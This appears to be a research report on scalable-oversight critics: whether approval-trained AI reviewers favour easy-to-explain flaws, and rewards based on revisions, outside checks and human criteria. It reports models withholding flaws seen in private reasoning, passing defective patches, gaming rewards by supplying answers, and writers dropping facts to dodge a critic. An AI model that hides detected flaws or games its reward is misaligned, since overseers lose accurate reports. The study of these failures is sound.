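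The benchmark could hide the bias because it lists a flaw only if a human or automated reviewer has pointed it out and the people or models assessing it have recognised it as real. It would therefore leave out a critical flaw that every reviewer omitted or that no assessor could understand. If the 105 pull requests contained nine more critical flaws like this, and no additional low-severity ones, DoorDash's reviewer would have found 25 of 49 critical flaws, or 51.0%, slightly less than its share of low-severity flaws. The result for GPT-5.5 is much more secure, because it would take more than 300 hidden critical flaws to bring its share of critical flaws below its share of low-severity ones.

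Pereira and colleagues used bugs that people discovered after the code was in place, so the selection doesn't depend on what a reviewer had noticed. Their results for the stronger models point the same way. When GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini checked and revised their own reviews, they found 45.8% and 48.8% of the high-severity bugs, but only 27.0% and 26.0% of the medium-severity ones. Two smaller models, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-OSS 20B, showed no clear difference. Pereira and colleagues used a language model to remove bugs that a reviewer could not infer from the code, and it may also have removed some of the most obscure ones.

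Neither benchmark compares a critic trained on approval with one trained in another way, so we can't tell whether a reviewer that found 80% of the critical flaws would have found more or fewer under different training. Both grade flaws by severity but not by how hard they are to explain. Severe bugs may be easier to find on average because many of them, like the crash on the ticket website, have obvious effects. A reviewer could find nearly all the severe bugs with obvious effects, miss every fault like the double sale, and still find a larger share of critical flaws than of minor ones. DoorDash labelled how verifiable each of the 105 pull requests was, and rated 13 as weak, but its published results do not break recall down by that label.

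## Tests that grade importance and clarity separately

A critique can earn a high rating because it identifies a serious flaw or because it is easy to read, and a single score doesn't show which. DoorDash's benchmark weights flaws by severity but doesn't measure how hard they are to explain. A better test would give each critique one score for how much it undermines the work and another for how easy it is to read. It would also need critiques that score well on one and badly on the other.

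### Separate scores for critiques of arguments

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (September 2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, score importance and clarity separately for critiques of philosophical and political arguments, which have no answer key. The dataset contains 951 critiques of 442 texts. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and five other people rated smaller shares. Rating a critique of a short text took 5 to 15 minutes.

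All the scores run from 0 to 1. Centrality is how much of the author's position would collapse if the claims the critique attacks were false, and strength is how far the critique refutes those claims. Their product, the share of the position that the critique refutes, measures importance. Correctness is the share of the critique that is true, so an accurate nitpick can score 1 for correctness and almost 0 for importance.

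Clarity depends on whether a reader who makes some effort can pin down what the critique means. A dense but rigorous proof may be hard to follow at first, but its meaning is precise, so it would generally get the top score of 1. A long technical account of the ticket website's double sale could also score 1, but its legibility would be low because most programmers would need a lot of time to confirm it. Raters who follow this definition won't mark a critique down just for being difficult, but their clarity scores can't show which flaws a hurried rater would give up on.

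One example in the dataset shows that clarity can be a poor guide to importance. An argument tries to derive a moral duty from facts alone: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, and all her beliefs are true, so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the premise about her belief already contains an "ought". This is wrong, because that premise only reports what she believes. Another critique correctly objects that calling all her beliefs true already endorses her moral beliefs. Three raters gave both critiques at least 0.9 for clarity. They gave the sound critique full marks for strength and the mistaken one at most 0.1.

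Claude Opus 4 gave the mistaken critique 0.9 for both strength and overall quality. A critic trained on this judge's scores would have received nearly the full reward for that critique.

The raters' overall scores start from importance but still depend partly on presentation. A perfect refutation in an unclear, rambling critique full of errors might get only 0.5. Developers who want critics to report serious flaws might therefore do better to reward the product of centrality and strength rather than the overall score. But raters can't reliably judge a critique they don't understand, so in one of their two measures of how well models imitate the raters, Cooper and colleagues ignore the importance scores of any critique with a clarity below 0.5.

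Experts applied the scores fairly consistently. On the critiques both rated, Oesterheld's scores differed from Cooper's by a weighted average of 0.139, while those of GPT-5, the best model tested, differed by 0.208. After raters spent seven or eight hours discussing a sample of 52 critiques, only three large disagreements remained. Few developers could give that much discussion to the thousands of ratings that train a critic.

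Models wrote about half the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak. Long critiques by the researchers were almost always strong. But the researchers had picked many of the model-written critiques because AI judges disagreed about them or rated them highly, sometimes wrongly, so they are not a fair sample of what models write. Raters could also often tell when a model had written a critique. The dataset doesn't show whether training on ratings caused the weakness.

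### Importance in reviews of scientific papers

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists spend 469 hours judging 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers. The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than each paper's top-rated human reviewer, but their correct criticisms were more often significant. This is evidence against AI reviewers having a general preference for trivial flaws, although the scientists also found that they exaggerated minor issues. The AI reviewers also had more reason to leave out small points, because they could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews averaged almost nine.

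The scientists rated a criticism's significance only if they had first marked it correct, and a correct criticism had to be clearly stated. A serious criticism that a scientist found unclear would therefore get no significance score, but a test for legibility bias needs scores for such criticisms.

*PRISM* instructs an AI judge to class flaws in a paper's clarity and presentation as minor. This partly explains why complaints about such flaws are so rare among those classed as critical, so their rarity is weaker evidence that surface flaws matter less. *CoCoReviewBench* (2026) scores how easy a review is to read separately from how many of the human reviewers' concerns it covers, so a readable review can still score badly for missing the main points.

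*PaperCritic* (Ryu, Cho and colleagues, 2026) used separate grades for soundness, severity and how directly a criticism challenged a main claim to train a critic. A language model graded some 23,000 criticisms of machine-learning papers. It rated 27.1% as sound and important, 27.9% as sound but not important, and the rest as not clearly sound. A reward for correctness alone would therefore have given full credit to unimportant criticisms about as often as to important ones.

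They rewarded their critic for both precision (the share of its criticisms that were sound and important) and recall (the share of known important concerns that it raised). It scored 45.1 on a combined measure of the two. The best critic of the same size that they trained by other methods, including rewarding overall preference, scored 23.7.

Changing the reward also changed which flaws the critic reported. Leaving importance out of the reward lowered recall from 51.4% to 35.2%. Rewarding precision alone raised precision from 47.4% to 65.0% but lowered recall to 10.3%, evidently because the critic reported very few flaws.

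The experiment by Ryu and colleagues comes closer than any other to directly testing legibility bias, but it leaves the main question open. They tested the critics on the same qualities they had trained their own critic to have, none of the rewards came directly from people's approval, and they did not grade how hard each concern was to understand.

### Errors that experts have explained

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of long solutions to difficult problems, with experts' descriptions of their flaws. The datasets cover medical exam questions; graduate-level science; university-level mathematics and related subjects; programming; and a mixture of law, surgery and Lojban, an artificial language with strict grammar.

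Some errors were a model's own mistakes, and others were introduced deliberately. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each medical question and explained what was wrong with GPT-4's answer. For the science problems, experts, most with PhDs, revised flawed solutions to try to fool a non-expert with time to search the internet, and marked the first incorrect step. For law, surgery and Lojban, at least two specialists checked every sentence.

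Recchia and colleagues tested newer models for the version published at the AAAI-26 conference. The table shows how often the best model identified the same error as the expert.

| Material | Best model | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Medical exam questions | 80.4% | 34.4% (one clinician) |
| Graduate-level science | 69.1% | 78.5% (o3, given a correct solution too) |
| Mathematics and related subjects | 87.4% | 90.5% (o3, given a correct solution too) |
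| Arguments that reach the wrong verdict on a program | 76.8% | 59.6% (human programmers) |
| Arguments that reach the right verdict on a program for a bad reason | 40.1% | 26.4% (human programmers) |
| Law | 81.9% | 58.7% (one expert) |
| Lojban | 86.6% | 86.7% (one expert) |
| Surgery | 81.9% | 84.6% (majority of three clinicians) |

The best models, all from 2025, often did as well as an expert or better. They did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict for a bad reason, but human programmers also often disagreed about what was wrong with these. On the science problems, GPT-4o was about as good as Claude Opus 4 at recognising that a solution was flawed, but worse at naming the error. The comparison with o3 suggests that models miss some errors in science and mathematics that they can find when given a correct solution. Omissions like these are not legibility bias, because the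 model failed to find the error.

A test that checks only verdicts can't show whether a reviewer identified the actual error in a flawed solution. In *RTLReviewBench* (2026), a test of reviewers for hardware designs, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 correctly rejected a design with a faulty reset, but both cited a legal piece of code as the error and never mentioned the reset.

*FindTheFlaws* does not grade errors for severity or legibility, and its rules for confirming an error may exclude some obscure ones. In the surgery set, two reviewers objected to 598 sentences and only one objected to another 479, which Recchia and colleagues left out of the evaluation. Many of these single objections may have been mistaken, but a serious flaw that only one specialist could recognise would also have been left out.

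### Defects that reviewers named and then passed

A critic can also find a flaw, explain it correctly and still decide that it doesn't matter. In *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) had three Claude 5.5 models review 90 patches to Django, a tool for building websites. Each model reviewed every patch at low, medium and high effort. Fifty-five of the patches were wrong but passed a benchmark's usual tests. They either failed stricter tests or mishandled an input that the official fix handled. The models wrote 495 reviews of these wrong patches.

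| | Rejected the patch | Accepted the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Named the defect | 146 | 111 |
| Named part of it | 23 | 64 |
| Did not name it | 36 | 115 |
| **Total** | 205 | 290 |

Of the 257 reviews that named the defect, 111 (43%) passed the patch anyway. These reviewers may have judged the defect's importance correctly, since they were told to reject a patch only if it failed to meet a requirement or had a functional defect that mattered. A language model later judged that the original problem report required the tested behaviour for 6 of the 55 patches and did not require it for 32. At high effort, Opus passed one of those 6 and 17 of those 32.

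Shen and colleagues did not determine why the reviewers passed patches whose defects they had named. Some probably gave a real defect too little weight, while others may have rightly concluded that it lay outside the task. (Language models also decided which reviews had named the defect, and no person checked them. Two of the three researchers are connected with a product that uses this kind of review.)

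More effort helped reviewers find defects. Opus named the defect in 23 wrong patches at low effort and 36 at high effort. Sonnet went from 25 to 34, and Haiku from 21 to 33. These counts include every review that named the defect, whatever its verdict. Effort may also have changed how reviewers weighed what they found.

Some of the 115 reviews that accepted a patch without naming its defect could reflect legibility bias, if the reviewers noticed the defect and left it out. Reviews that named the defect but still accepted the patch do not show this bias, because anyone who reads them will learn about the defect. They are still dangerous if a company's software uses only the verdict.

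Models sometimes fail to report flaws they have detected. In *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026), Opus 4.7's private reasoning accurately described a defect that the model did not report, whereas Grok-4 seemed never to have detected the defect it left out. A report's format can also exclude flaws. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an AI judge's scoring form had no category for 15 of 30 confirmed kinds of fault. A test therefore has to record what a critic can detect, what it writes and what verdict it gives.

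### A proposed direct test

The following design is this report's own proposal and adds detail to the direct test outlined earlier. It uses pairs of real flaws that do equal harm but differ in how easy they are to understand, and measures how much training changes how often a critic reports each flaw.

1. Researchers collect flaws that came to light after the work was in use, and experts grade their severity from the harm they did. Planted bugs would probably include too few obscure flaws.
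2. The researchers measure each flaw's legibility on people like those who will rate the critiques. Five people read an accurate account of the flaw, and five others read an equally polished account of a false flaw in the same work. Each has ten minutes to decide whether the claim is true. The legibility score is the share who accept the true account minus the share who accept the false one.
3. The researchers pair flaws of equal severity but different legibility. They also match the flaws on how often the untrained critic detects them in response to a direct question.
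4. They train one copy of the critic on approval ratings and another on known flaws, with more credit for severe ones. Both copies get the same amount of training and the same limit on comments, and neither trains on the paired flaws.
5. Before and after training, each copy writes 100 critiques of each piece of work. A flaw's reporting rate is the share of critiques that name it.

On the ticket website, a test might pair the double sale with a seating plan that lists one seat too many, so that the site sells a seat that does not exist. Either fault leaves a customer without a seat, but a rater can confirm the extra seat by counting.

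The table shows invented results in which approval ratings create a strong bias.

| | Reporting rate, legible flaws | Reporting rate, obscure flaws | Rise for legible flaws minus rise for obscure ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 40% | |
| After training on approval | 60% | 30% | 30 points |
| After training on known flaws | 60% | 55% | 5 points |

The estimated effect of approval ratings is 30 − 5 = 25 points. The 5 points are subtracted because critics may find it harder to learn to report obscure flaws under any reward. Some of the direct questions that check what each copy can still detect after training should be about flaws that are not there, in case the critic agrees with every suggestion.

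Comparing equally severe flaws isolates the effect of legibility, but it doesn't show whether critics report minor flaws instead of serious ones. To test that, the researchers would also need works that each contain one severe, obscure flaw and one minor, legible flaw, and they would have to limit the critic to one comment. The harm from the severe flaw should far outweigh the effort of checking it, so that the critic has no good reason to leave it out.

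With 250 pairs, measuring legibility would take about 830 hours of raters' time, less than twice what Kim and colleagues' scientists spent. If the effect had a standard deviation of 40 points across pairs, the estimate would be accurate to within about 5 points. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, since two runs with the same reward can produce different critics.

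An estimate of 2 points would then rule out an effect of 10 points or more. That would refute the claim that approval ratings strongly bias critics towards easy-to-understand flaws, at least for raters and flaws like those in the test. The claim would also fail if both copies shifted equally towards easy-to-understand flaws, because something other than the ratings would have caused the shift.

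## Training critics on what their critiques achieve

Developers can have a model revise the work in response to a critique and reward the critic for the improvement, rather than for how well the critique reads. A critique that people find hard to follow can earn a high reward, as long as the reviser can use it and developers can reliably tell that the work improved. Saunders and colleagues tested their helpfulness score on revisions in 2022, and the addressed rate is a rough measure of what comments achieve in daily use. More recent projects train critics directly on the results of their critiques, a different aim from convincing a judge.

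### What a critique adds

Downstream utility is how much a critique improves a later result. When the result is a revised answer,

downstream utility = average quality of revisions made with the critique − average quality of revisions made without one

Revisions made with a critique have to be compared with revisions made without one, because a model often improves its work just by looking at it again. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) made this comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They had a model damage good answers to 500 difficult questions in four ways, for example by dropping the condition from a database command so that it deletes every user instead of only the inactive ones. They then asked a reviser to improve each damaged answer, with or without feedback about the error.

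Feedback raised Gemini 3 Flash's repair rate by about 9 percentage points, from 86.3% to 95.6%, and that of the much smaller and weaker Qwen3-8B by about 35 points, from 42.7% to 77.9%. Feedback from a real critic would probably help less, because the model that wrote this feedback had also inserted the errors and knew exactly what was wrong.

The ticket website shows what happens without this baseline. Suppose its code has three flaws: the empty-basket crash (severity 8), the double sale (10) and the misleading variable name (2). Without a critique, a reviser repairs the crash 90% of the time, the name 30% and the double sale 5%, which removes 7.2 + 0.6 + 0.5 = 8.3 points of harm on average. If a critique reports the crash or the name, the reviser always repairs that flaw. If it reports the double sale, the reviser repairs it 50% of the time. If it reports the invented discount bug, the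 reviser breaks a working discount, which does 3 points of harm.

| Critique | Average harm removed | Downstream utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.3 | |
| Empty-basket crash | 9.1 | 0.8 |
| Misleading variable name | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Double sale | 12.8 | 4.5 |
| Invented discount bug | 5.3 | −3.0 |

Every revision is better than the original code, even the one that follows the invented bug. Only comparing the revisions with the baseline shows that reporting the invented bug did harm, and that reporting the crash added little because the reviser would usually have noticed it anyway. The double sale, which scored lower than the other two claims under approval ratings, now scores highest.

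The baseline matters when developers decide whether a critique is worth having, or compare critiques of different work. It doesn't affect which critique of the same code scores highest, because developers subtract the same 8.3 points from each.

### Rewarding better revisions

In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement*, Yu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) trained language models to critique conversation, summaries, answers to questions, mathematics and code.

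1. A model answers a question, and a critic writes four critiques of the answer.
2. The model that wrote the answer revises it five times in response to each critique.
3. An AI judge compares each revision with the original answer twice, with the order swapped. The critique gets 1 if the judge prefers the revision, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The average of these ten results is the critique's score.
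4. Training makes high-scoring critiques more likely.

The training aims for

new probability of a critique ∝ old probability × e^(score / β)

where β controls how strongly the scores change the critic. If β is 0.2, for example, a critique with a score of 0.9 becomes about 7.4 times as likely relative to one with a score of 0.5. Subtracting a constant from all the scores for one answer would make no difference, so the method can do without the baseline during training.

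For comparison, Yu and colleagues trained other critics by having the same AI judge choose the better of two critiques. They started both kinds of training from the same five models and used GPT-4 to compare the resulting revisions with the originals. A score of 100 in the table would mean that GPT-4 preferred every revision.

| Critique came from | Score |
|---|---|
| No critic (the model revised unaided) | 72.6 |
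| The five critics before training | 63.6 to 75.8 |
| Critics trained on judgements of critiques | 72.3 to 74.2 |
| Critics trained on revisions | 78.8 to 84.3 |

Critics trained on which critiques looked better were hardly more useful than no critic at all. The pattern also appeared where there were correct answers to check. On a set of hard mathematics problems, the revised answers were right 22.9% of the time without a critic, 21.9% with a critic trained on judgements of critiques and 32.3% with one trained on revisions. (Both critics started from Llama 3 8B.)

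This is an unusually direct comparison of the two kinds of reward, but the approval came from an AI judge, not people. The training methods also differed in other ways. Training on revisions used forty judgements per answer, while training on approval compared only two pairs of critiques. When Yu and colleagues cut the forty judgements to four, the critics trained on revisions did slightly worse but remained clearly ahead.

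People also compared the critiques and the resulting revisions for 200 answers. They preferred the revision-trained critic's critiques to those of the much larger Llama 3 70B by 50.5 percentage points, but preferred the resulting revisions by only 19.5 points. The revision-trained critic also beat the critic trained on judgements of critiques, by 8.5 points on critiques and 20.5 points on revisions. People therefore thought much better of the judgement-trained critic's critiques than of Llama 3 70B's, although the two led to about equally good revisions. The judgement-trained critic tended to write thorough analyses with vague suggestions. The appeal of these critiques resembles that of the padded reviews in Goldberg and colleagues' experiment.

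Like the measure in Saunders and colleagues' revision experiment, the score counts better revisions without measuring how much better they are. In the ticket website example, suppose the judge prefers any revision that repairs something. A reviser given the comment about the variable name always repairs at least that flaw, so the comment scores 100%. A reviser given the report of the double sale has a 3.5% chance of repairing nothing (0.1 × 0.7 × 0.5), so the report scores 96.5%. The critic would learn to prefer the comment about the name, although reporting the double sale removes more harm. Developers can avoid this by rewarding the size of the improvement, if they can measure it.

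### Detecting errors and helping to repair them

A critic of mathematics solutions must both recognise whether a solution is wrong and give useful advice. *Critique-RL* shows that a reward based only on the revised answer can fail to teach both skills. In its early experiments, a fixed model solved school mathematics problems and revised its solutions after reading a critique. The researchers, who knew the correct answers, tried three rewards.

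- **A correct revision:** the critic gets 1 if the revised answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.
- **The change in correctness:** the critic gets 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, −1 for the reverse and 0 if nothing changes.
- **Extra credit for repairs:** the critic gets 1 for turning a wrong answer into a right one, 0.2 for leaving a right answer right and 0 if the revised answer is wrong.

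Critics trained with either of the first two rewards became too cautious. They spoiled fewer correct answers but did not get much better at repairing wrong ones. The two rewards differ only by whether the original answer was right, which is the same for every critique of that answer, so it makes sense that they had the same effect. With the third reward, which gave extra credit for repairs, the critic repaired more wrong answers but did not get much better at leaving correct ones alone. Each of the three rewards made the critic better at judging one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at judging the other.

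The researchers therefore split the training into two stages. In the first, the critic earns 1 for correctly saying whether the original answer is right, whatever happens to the revision. In the second, its reward is

1 if the revised answer is right + 0.2 if the critic's verdict was right

with a penalty for drifting too far from the critic that the first stage produced. The table shows the results on harder mathematics problems, with a model of three billion parameters in both roles.

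| Critic | Final answers right | Critic's verdicts right |
|---|---|---|
| None (first answers) | 36.9% | |
| Trained by imitation | 44.2% | 66.5% |
| Best critic rewarded only for revisions | 46.1% | 69.3% |
| First stage only | 45.9% | 78.7% |
| Both stages | 48.6% | 82.8% |

After the first stage, the critic was much better at spotting wrong answers than the best critic rewarded only for revisions, but the final answers were no more accurate. The second stage seems to have improved the explanations. When the researchers told the system which answers were wrong, so that only the quality of the advice mattered, the fully trained critic raised accuracy to 53.3%, compared with 50.2% for the best critic rewarded only for revisions.

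The 36.9% is not a proper baseline for downstream utility because the model had no second attempt. But the system also did better than a majority vote among three times as many unrevised answers, so extra computing does not explain the whole benefit.

A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, whereas a website can meet some requirements and fail others. Meng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Loop, Not Just the Page*, adapted the two stages to web pages that a program can test by clicking through them. The critic reads only the requirements and the code, and says which requirements the page meets. Its score for detection is

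share of unmet requirements it identifies + share of met requirements it identifies − 1

A critic therefore scores 0 if it calls every requirement met or every requirement unmet. For the first fifteen rounds of training, this score is the whole reward. After that, the reward also includes the average improvement in the page's test results after several revisions. Meng and colleagues keep the detection score in the reward so that a critic can't make up for a wrong diagnosis by prompting a lucky improvement.

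Their reward depends on the size of the improvement, so it would favour reporting the double sale more strongly than a reward that only counted better revisions. However, the critic gives verdicts only on requirements stated in the task. If the task didn't say that two buyers must not get the same seat, the double sale could affect only the part of the reward that measures improvement, and only if a test covered it. The full system scored 41.5 on a test of working web pages, 11.3 points more than the original model. Meng and colleagues had also trained it to write and revise pages, so better critiques account for only part of that gain.

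### Correct answers after useless critiques

Developers can also filter finished critiques by whether the revised answer is correct. The system in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* applies this filter to a small model's critiques of a larger model's answers, but also checks each critique for relevance and usefulness. The paper warns that checking only the revised answer could let through critiques that are vague, irrelevant or did not cause the improvement.

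Most critiques that pass by leading to a correct revision could be useless. Suppose that 30% of critiques are useful, and that a wrong answer becomes right 80% of the time after a useful critique and 50% of the time after a useless one. Out of 100 critiques of wrong answers, 24 useful and 35 useless ones would then pass, so about 59% of those that passed would be useless. If the original answer was already right, even an empty critique would pass, provided that the reviser left the answer unchanged.

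The paper's own experiments suggest that revising can help even when the critique is poor. The researchers gave a model sixteen attempts at each task in an instruction-following test and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model solved 77.8% of the tasks without revising, 90.9% when it revised using a critique that had once turned a wrong answer into a right one, and 88.0% when it used a critique that had once done the reverse. Some tasks had no such harmful critique, so the last figure partly reflects ordinary critiques. Even so, much of the improvement probably came from having a second attempt.

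On difficult science questions, the quality of the critique mattered more. The model solved 83.8% without revising, 92.4% with the helpful critiques and 83.3% with the harmful ones. The researchers used the correct answers to choose the helpful critiques, so the 92.4% figure somewhat overstates how much those critiques help.

The method uses the filtered critiques to train the larger model, not the critic, so these experiments show little about how a critic would change if developers trained it on critiques that had passed both checks. The larger model learns to answer as it would after reading a critique, but without seeing one. Its accuracy at following instructions rose from 61.6% to as much as 68.7%. On science questions, its accuracy rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the end of training.

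### Whether good judges write useful critiques

Developers could simply train critics to judge well if the critiques of accurate judges reliably led to better revisions. Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), using a benchmark called JETTS. Six of the AI judges, with 7 billion to 70 billion parameters, could write critiques. Several other models solved mathematics and programming problems or followed instructions, then revised their answers up to nine times in response to a judge's critiques. The judge then chose the best version.

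Zhou and colleagues compared the chosen revision with both the model's ordinary answer and the judge's choice from ten separate answers. They divided the revision's performance by that of each alternative and kept the lower ratio. The averages for the six judges ranged from 0.941 to 0.996, all below 1, so none of the judges gave a net benefit. The test is demanding because the revision had to beat both alternatives. It often beat one but never clearly beat both.

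Zhou and colleagues also read more than 100 revisions. They found that judges praised answers with real mistakes because the answers were easy to follow, and criticised correct answers for minor style issues. Some of these criticisms led the model to replace a right answer with a wrong one.

A critic that favours easily understood flaws might well behave like this. But the judges may have missed the mistakes, and Zhou and colleagues did not trace the focus on style to any part of the judges' training. The result does show that a critic can focus on surface flaws when its training has not rewarded it for the revisions that follow.

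*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) found that a more accurate judge was not always more useful. The researchers had AI judges check answers to medical and scientific questions against lists of criteria, and used the results to train other models. When the judge was GPT-OSS-20B, scores out of ten were less accurate than yes/no verdicts in all four settings, but training with the scores produced a better model in seven of eight comparisons. This is probably because the scores could separate answers that got identical yes/no verdicts.

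Zhang and colleagues tested written feedback as well as verdicts. One revision after a judge's feedback raised the average score in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. They compared the revisions with first answers, so some of the gain may have come from simply trying again. The judges were also newer than those in JETTS and had access to the criteria before suggesting improvements. This access may have kept their feedback from focusing on style.

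### Letting an outside check decide

A critic can also earn its reward without a revision, by predicting a specific failure that someone or something else can check. *RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models to write short biographies and computer code in this way. The critic reads the output and names one thing that is probably wrong, such as a date or a case that the code can't handle. If an outside check shows that the critic is right, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the writer gets 0; otherwise the rewards are reversed.

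For eight-sentence biographies, this training raised the share of correct facts from 65.3% to 88.9%. Training with every fact checked reached 86.7% and needed more than five times as many checks. The gains for code were smaller. One model's average score rose from 55.1 to 56.6, compared with 55.9 after training on a much larger set of problems with ready-made tests.

On the ticket website, the critic could be rewarded if a test with two simultaneous buyers exposed the flaw, whether or not a rater could have followed the critic's explanation. The critic would still get no reward for pointing out failures that nobody knows how to test.

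The reward also doesn't depend on severity. A critic gets as much reward for finding a wrong birth year as for finding a false claim that someone committed a crime, so its best strategy is to name the error it has the highest confidence in. It might therefore favour trivial errors whether or not people find them easier to understand. Developers could reduce this by rewarding critics more for finding severe errors.

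When Wu and colleagues made the check return random results, the share of correct facts fell slightly, from its starting level of 61.9% to 60.7%. In another variation, they used a reliable check but stopped training the critic. The writer learnt to avoid what the critic looked for, partly by leaving facts out. The share of correct facts rose to 82.5%, but the average number of correct facts per biography fell from 19.6 to 17.8. With a critic that kept learning, the share was almost as high, at 81.7%, and the average number of correct facts rose to 21.6.

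### What outcome rewards get wrong

A critic can improve a revision by solving the task itself. If a critique of a mathematics solution ends with the correct answer, the reviser only has to copy it, and the critic gets the full reward without explaining any errors. A programmer might be happy with a corrected program, but someone supervising an AI system would learn little about what had been wrong. This risk is inferred from how the reward works, not measured.

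Developers could check for it by removing any corrected answer from the critique and measuring how much utility remains. Another test could build on the three versions of feedback that Don-Yehiya and colleagues created. One explained how to fix the error, another only described it, and the third said only that the answer was wrong. If a critic's advice were no more useful than saying the answer was wrong, its explanation would not be helping.

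Rewarding revisions also favours flaws that the reviser can repair. In the ticket example, a critique's utility is

(chance of repair with the critique − chance of repair without it) × severity

A report of the double sale has a utility of (0.50 − 0.05) × 10 = 4.5. If a weaker reviser repaired the flaw only 15% of the time after reading the report, and nothing else changed, the utility would fall to 1.0. The comment about the variable name would then score higher, at 1.4. A critic could end up omitting the double sale because the reviser is unlikely to repair it, just as a critic trained on approval ratings could omit it because the report is unlikely to convince a rater. But a human programmer who read the report and couldn't repair the flaw could still stop selling tickets and call a database engineer.

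A stronger reviser reduces this problem, but it may understand critiques that people can't. It could read all three files at once and need only a short technical hint about the order in which they run. Rewarding a critic for helping such a reviser wouldn't train it to set out the two buyers' actions step by step for a human reader. Kirchner and colleagues found a "legibility tax" in mathematics solutions, which makes this a reasonable worry.

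Yu and colleagues' human evaluation is somewhat reassuring because people generally preferred the revision-trained critic's critiques, and clear, specific suggestions were among its strengths. But the critic's revisers were models from 2023 and 2024, several of them small, and they probably needed clear instructions. Training with a weak reviser encourages a critic to explain flaws well but discourages it from reporting flaws that are hard to repair. A strong reviser has the opposite effects. One compromise would be to have a strong model make the repair but require the critic to explain the flaw to a weaker model.

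All of these methods also need a reliable way to tell whether the result is better. Ordinary tests of the ticket website might simulate only one buyer at a time. The code would then pass both before and after a repair that stopped it from selling the same seat twice, so a critic would get no reward for reporting the flaw. Similarly, the faulty Django patches that Shen and colleagues studied had passed a benchmark's usual tests.

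AI judges can miss repairs too. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took cases where a revision made with feedback had repaired the error and one made without feedback had not, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which was better. The judge chose the repaired answer only 54.6% of the time when Gemini 3 Flash had written the revisions, and 80.9% of the time when the smaller Qwen3-8B had. In real conversations the figures were 34% and 54%, but these are less reliable because human checks only weakly matched the automatic labels of which answers were repaired.

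The researchers also had Gemini 3 Flash judge Qwen3-8B's revisions. Gemini chose the repaired answer 87.7% of the time when Qwen could fix the error without feedback, but only 72.2% when Qwen had fixed it only with feedback. An AI judge may therefore be least reliable on the errors where critiques are most valuable. If such a judge decides the critic's reward, the critic could again score higher by prompting visible style changes than by reporting an obscure fault.

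### Human critiques as criteria

A model can be rewarded for a bad critique if its verdict is correct, much as it can after a lucky revision. *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) addresses this problem in models that compare two answers, write a critique and say which answer is better. Such a model can choose correctly half the time by guessing, so rewarding only its choice can reinforce critiques that are wrong or irrelevant. The method uses critiques written by people to decide which points a good critique should cover.

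1. An AI model extracts the main points from human critiques of pairs of answers.
2. A second model learns from these examples to list the points that matter for a new pair, including pairs that no person has criticised.
3. A third model checks whether a critique covers each point correctly, omits it or gets it wrong.
4. The critic gets nothing for choosing the wrong answer. For choosing the right one, it gets 1 plus a bonus that depends on how well it covers the points.

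The bonus is proportional to

2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m is the number of points the critique covers correctly, u the number it omits or covers incompletely and e the number it gets wrong. A critique that covers three of five points correctly, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or about 0.67. An error costs more than an omission.

Li and colleagues had human critiques for only 12,000 of their 60,000 training examples. An AI judge measured the reliability of their models' critiques by comparing them with human-written ones. In one of their models, 17.1% of the correct choices came with an unreliable critique, compared with 25.8% without the bonus. The critiques also led to larger improvements when two other models used them to revise answers, so the benefit was not limited to resembling human critiques.

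Here, people list the flaws in the work themselves instead of approving or rejecting a finished critique, so a model can't win their approval by writing persuasively. A critic also gains nothing by replacing an important flaw on the list with one that is easier to understand but isn't on it.

But the list can contain only the kinds of points that people notice and can put into words. If the human critics overlooked faults like the double sale, the model that learns from them would probably leave such faults off its lists, and a critic would earn no bonus for reporting one. The formula also gives every point the same weight, so if both the variable name and the double sale were on the list, a critic would get as much for mentioning one as the other. Developers could weight the points by severity and add flaws that people discovered only after the work was in use.
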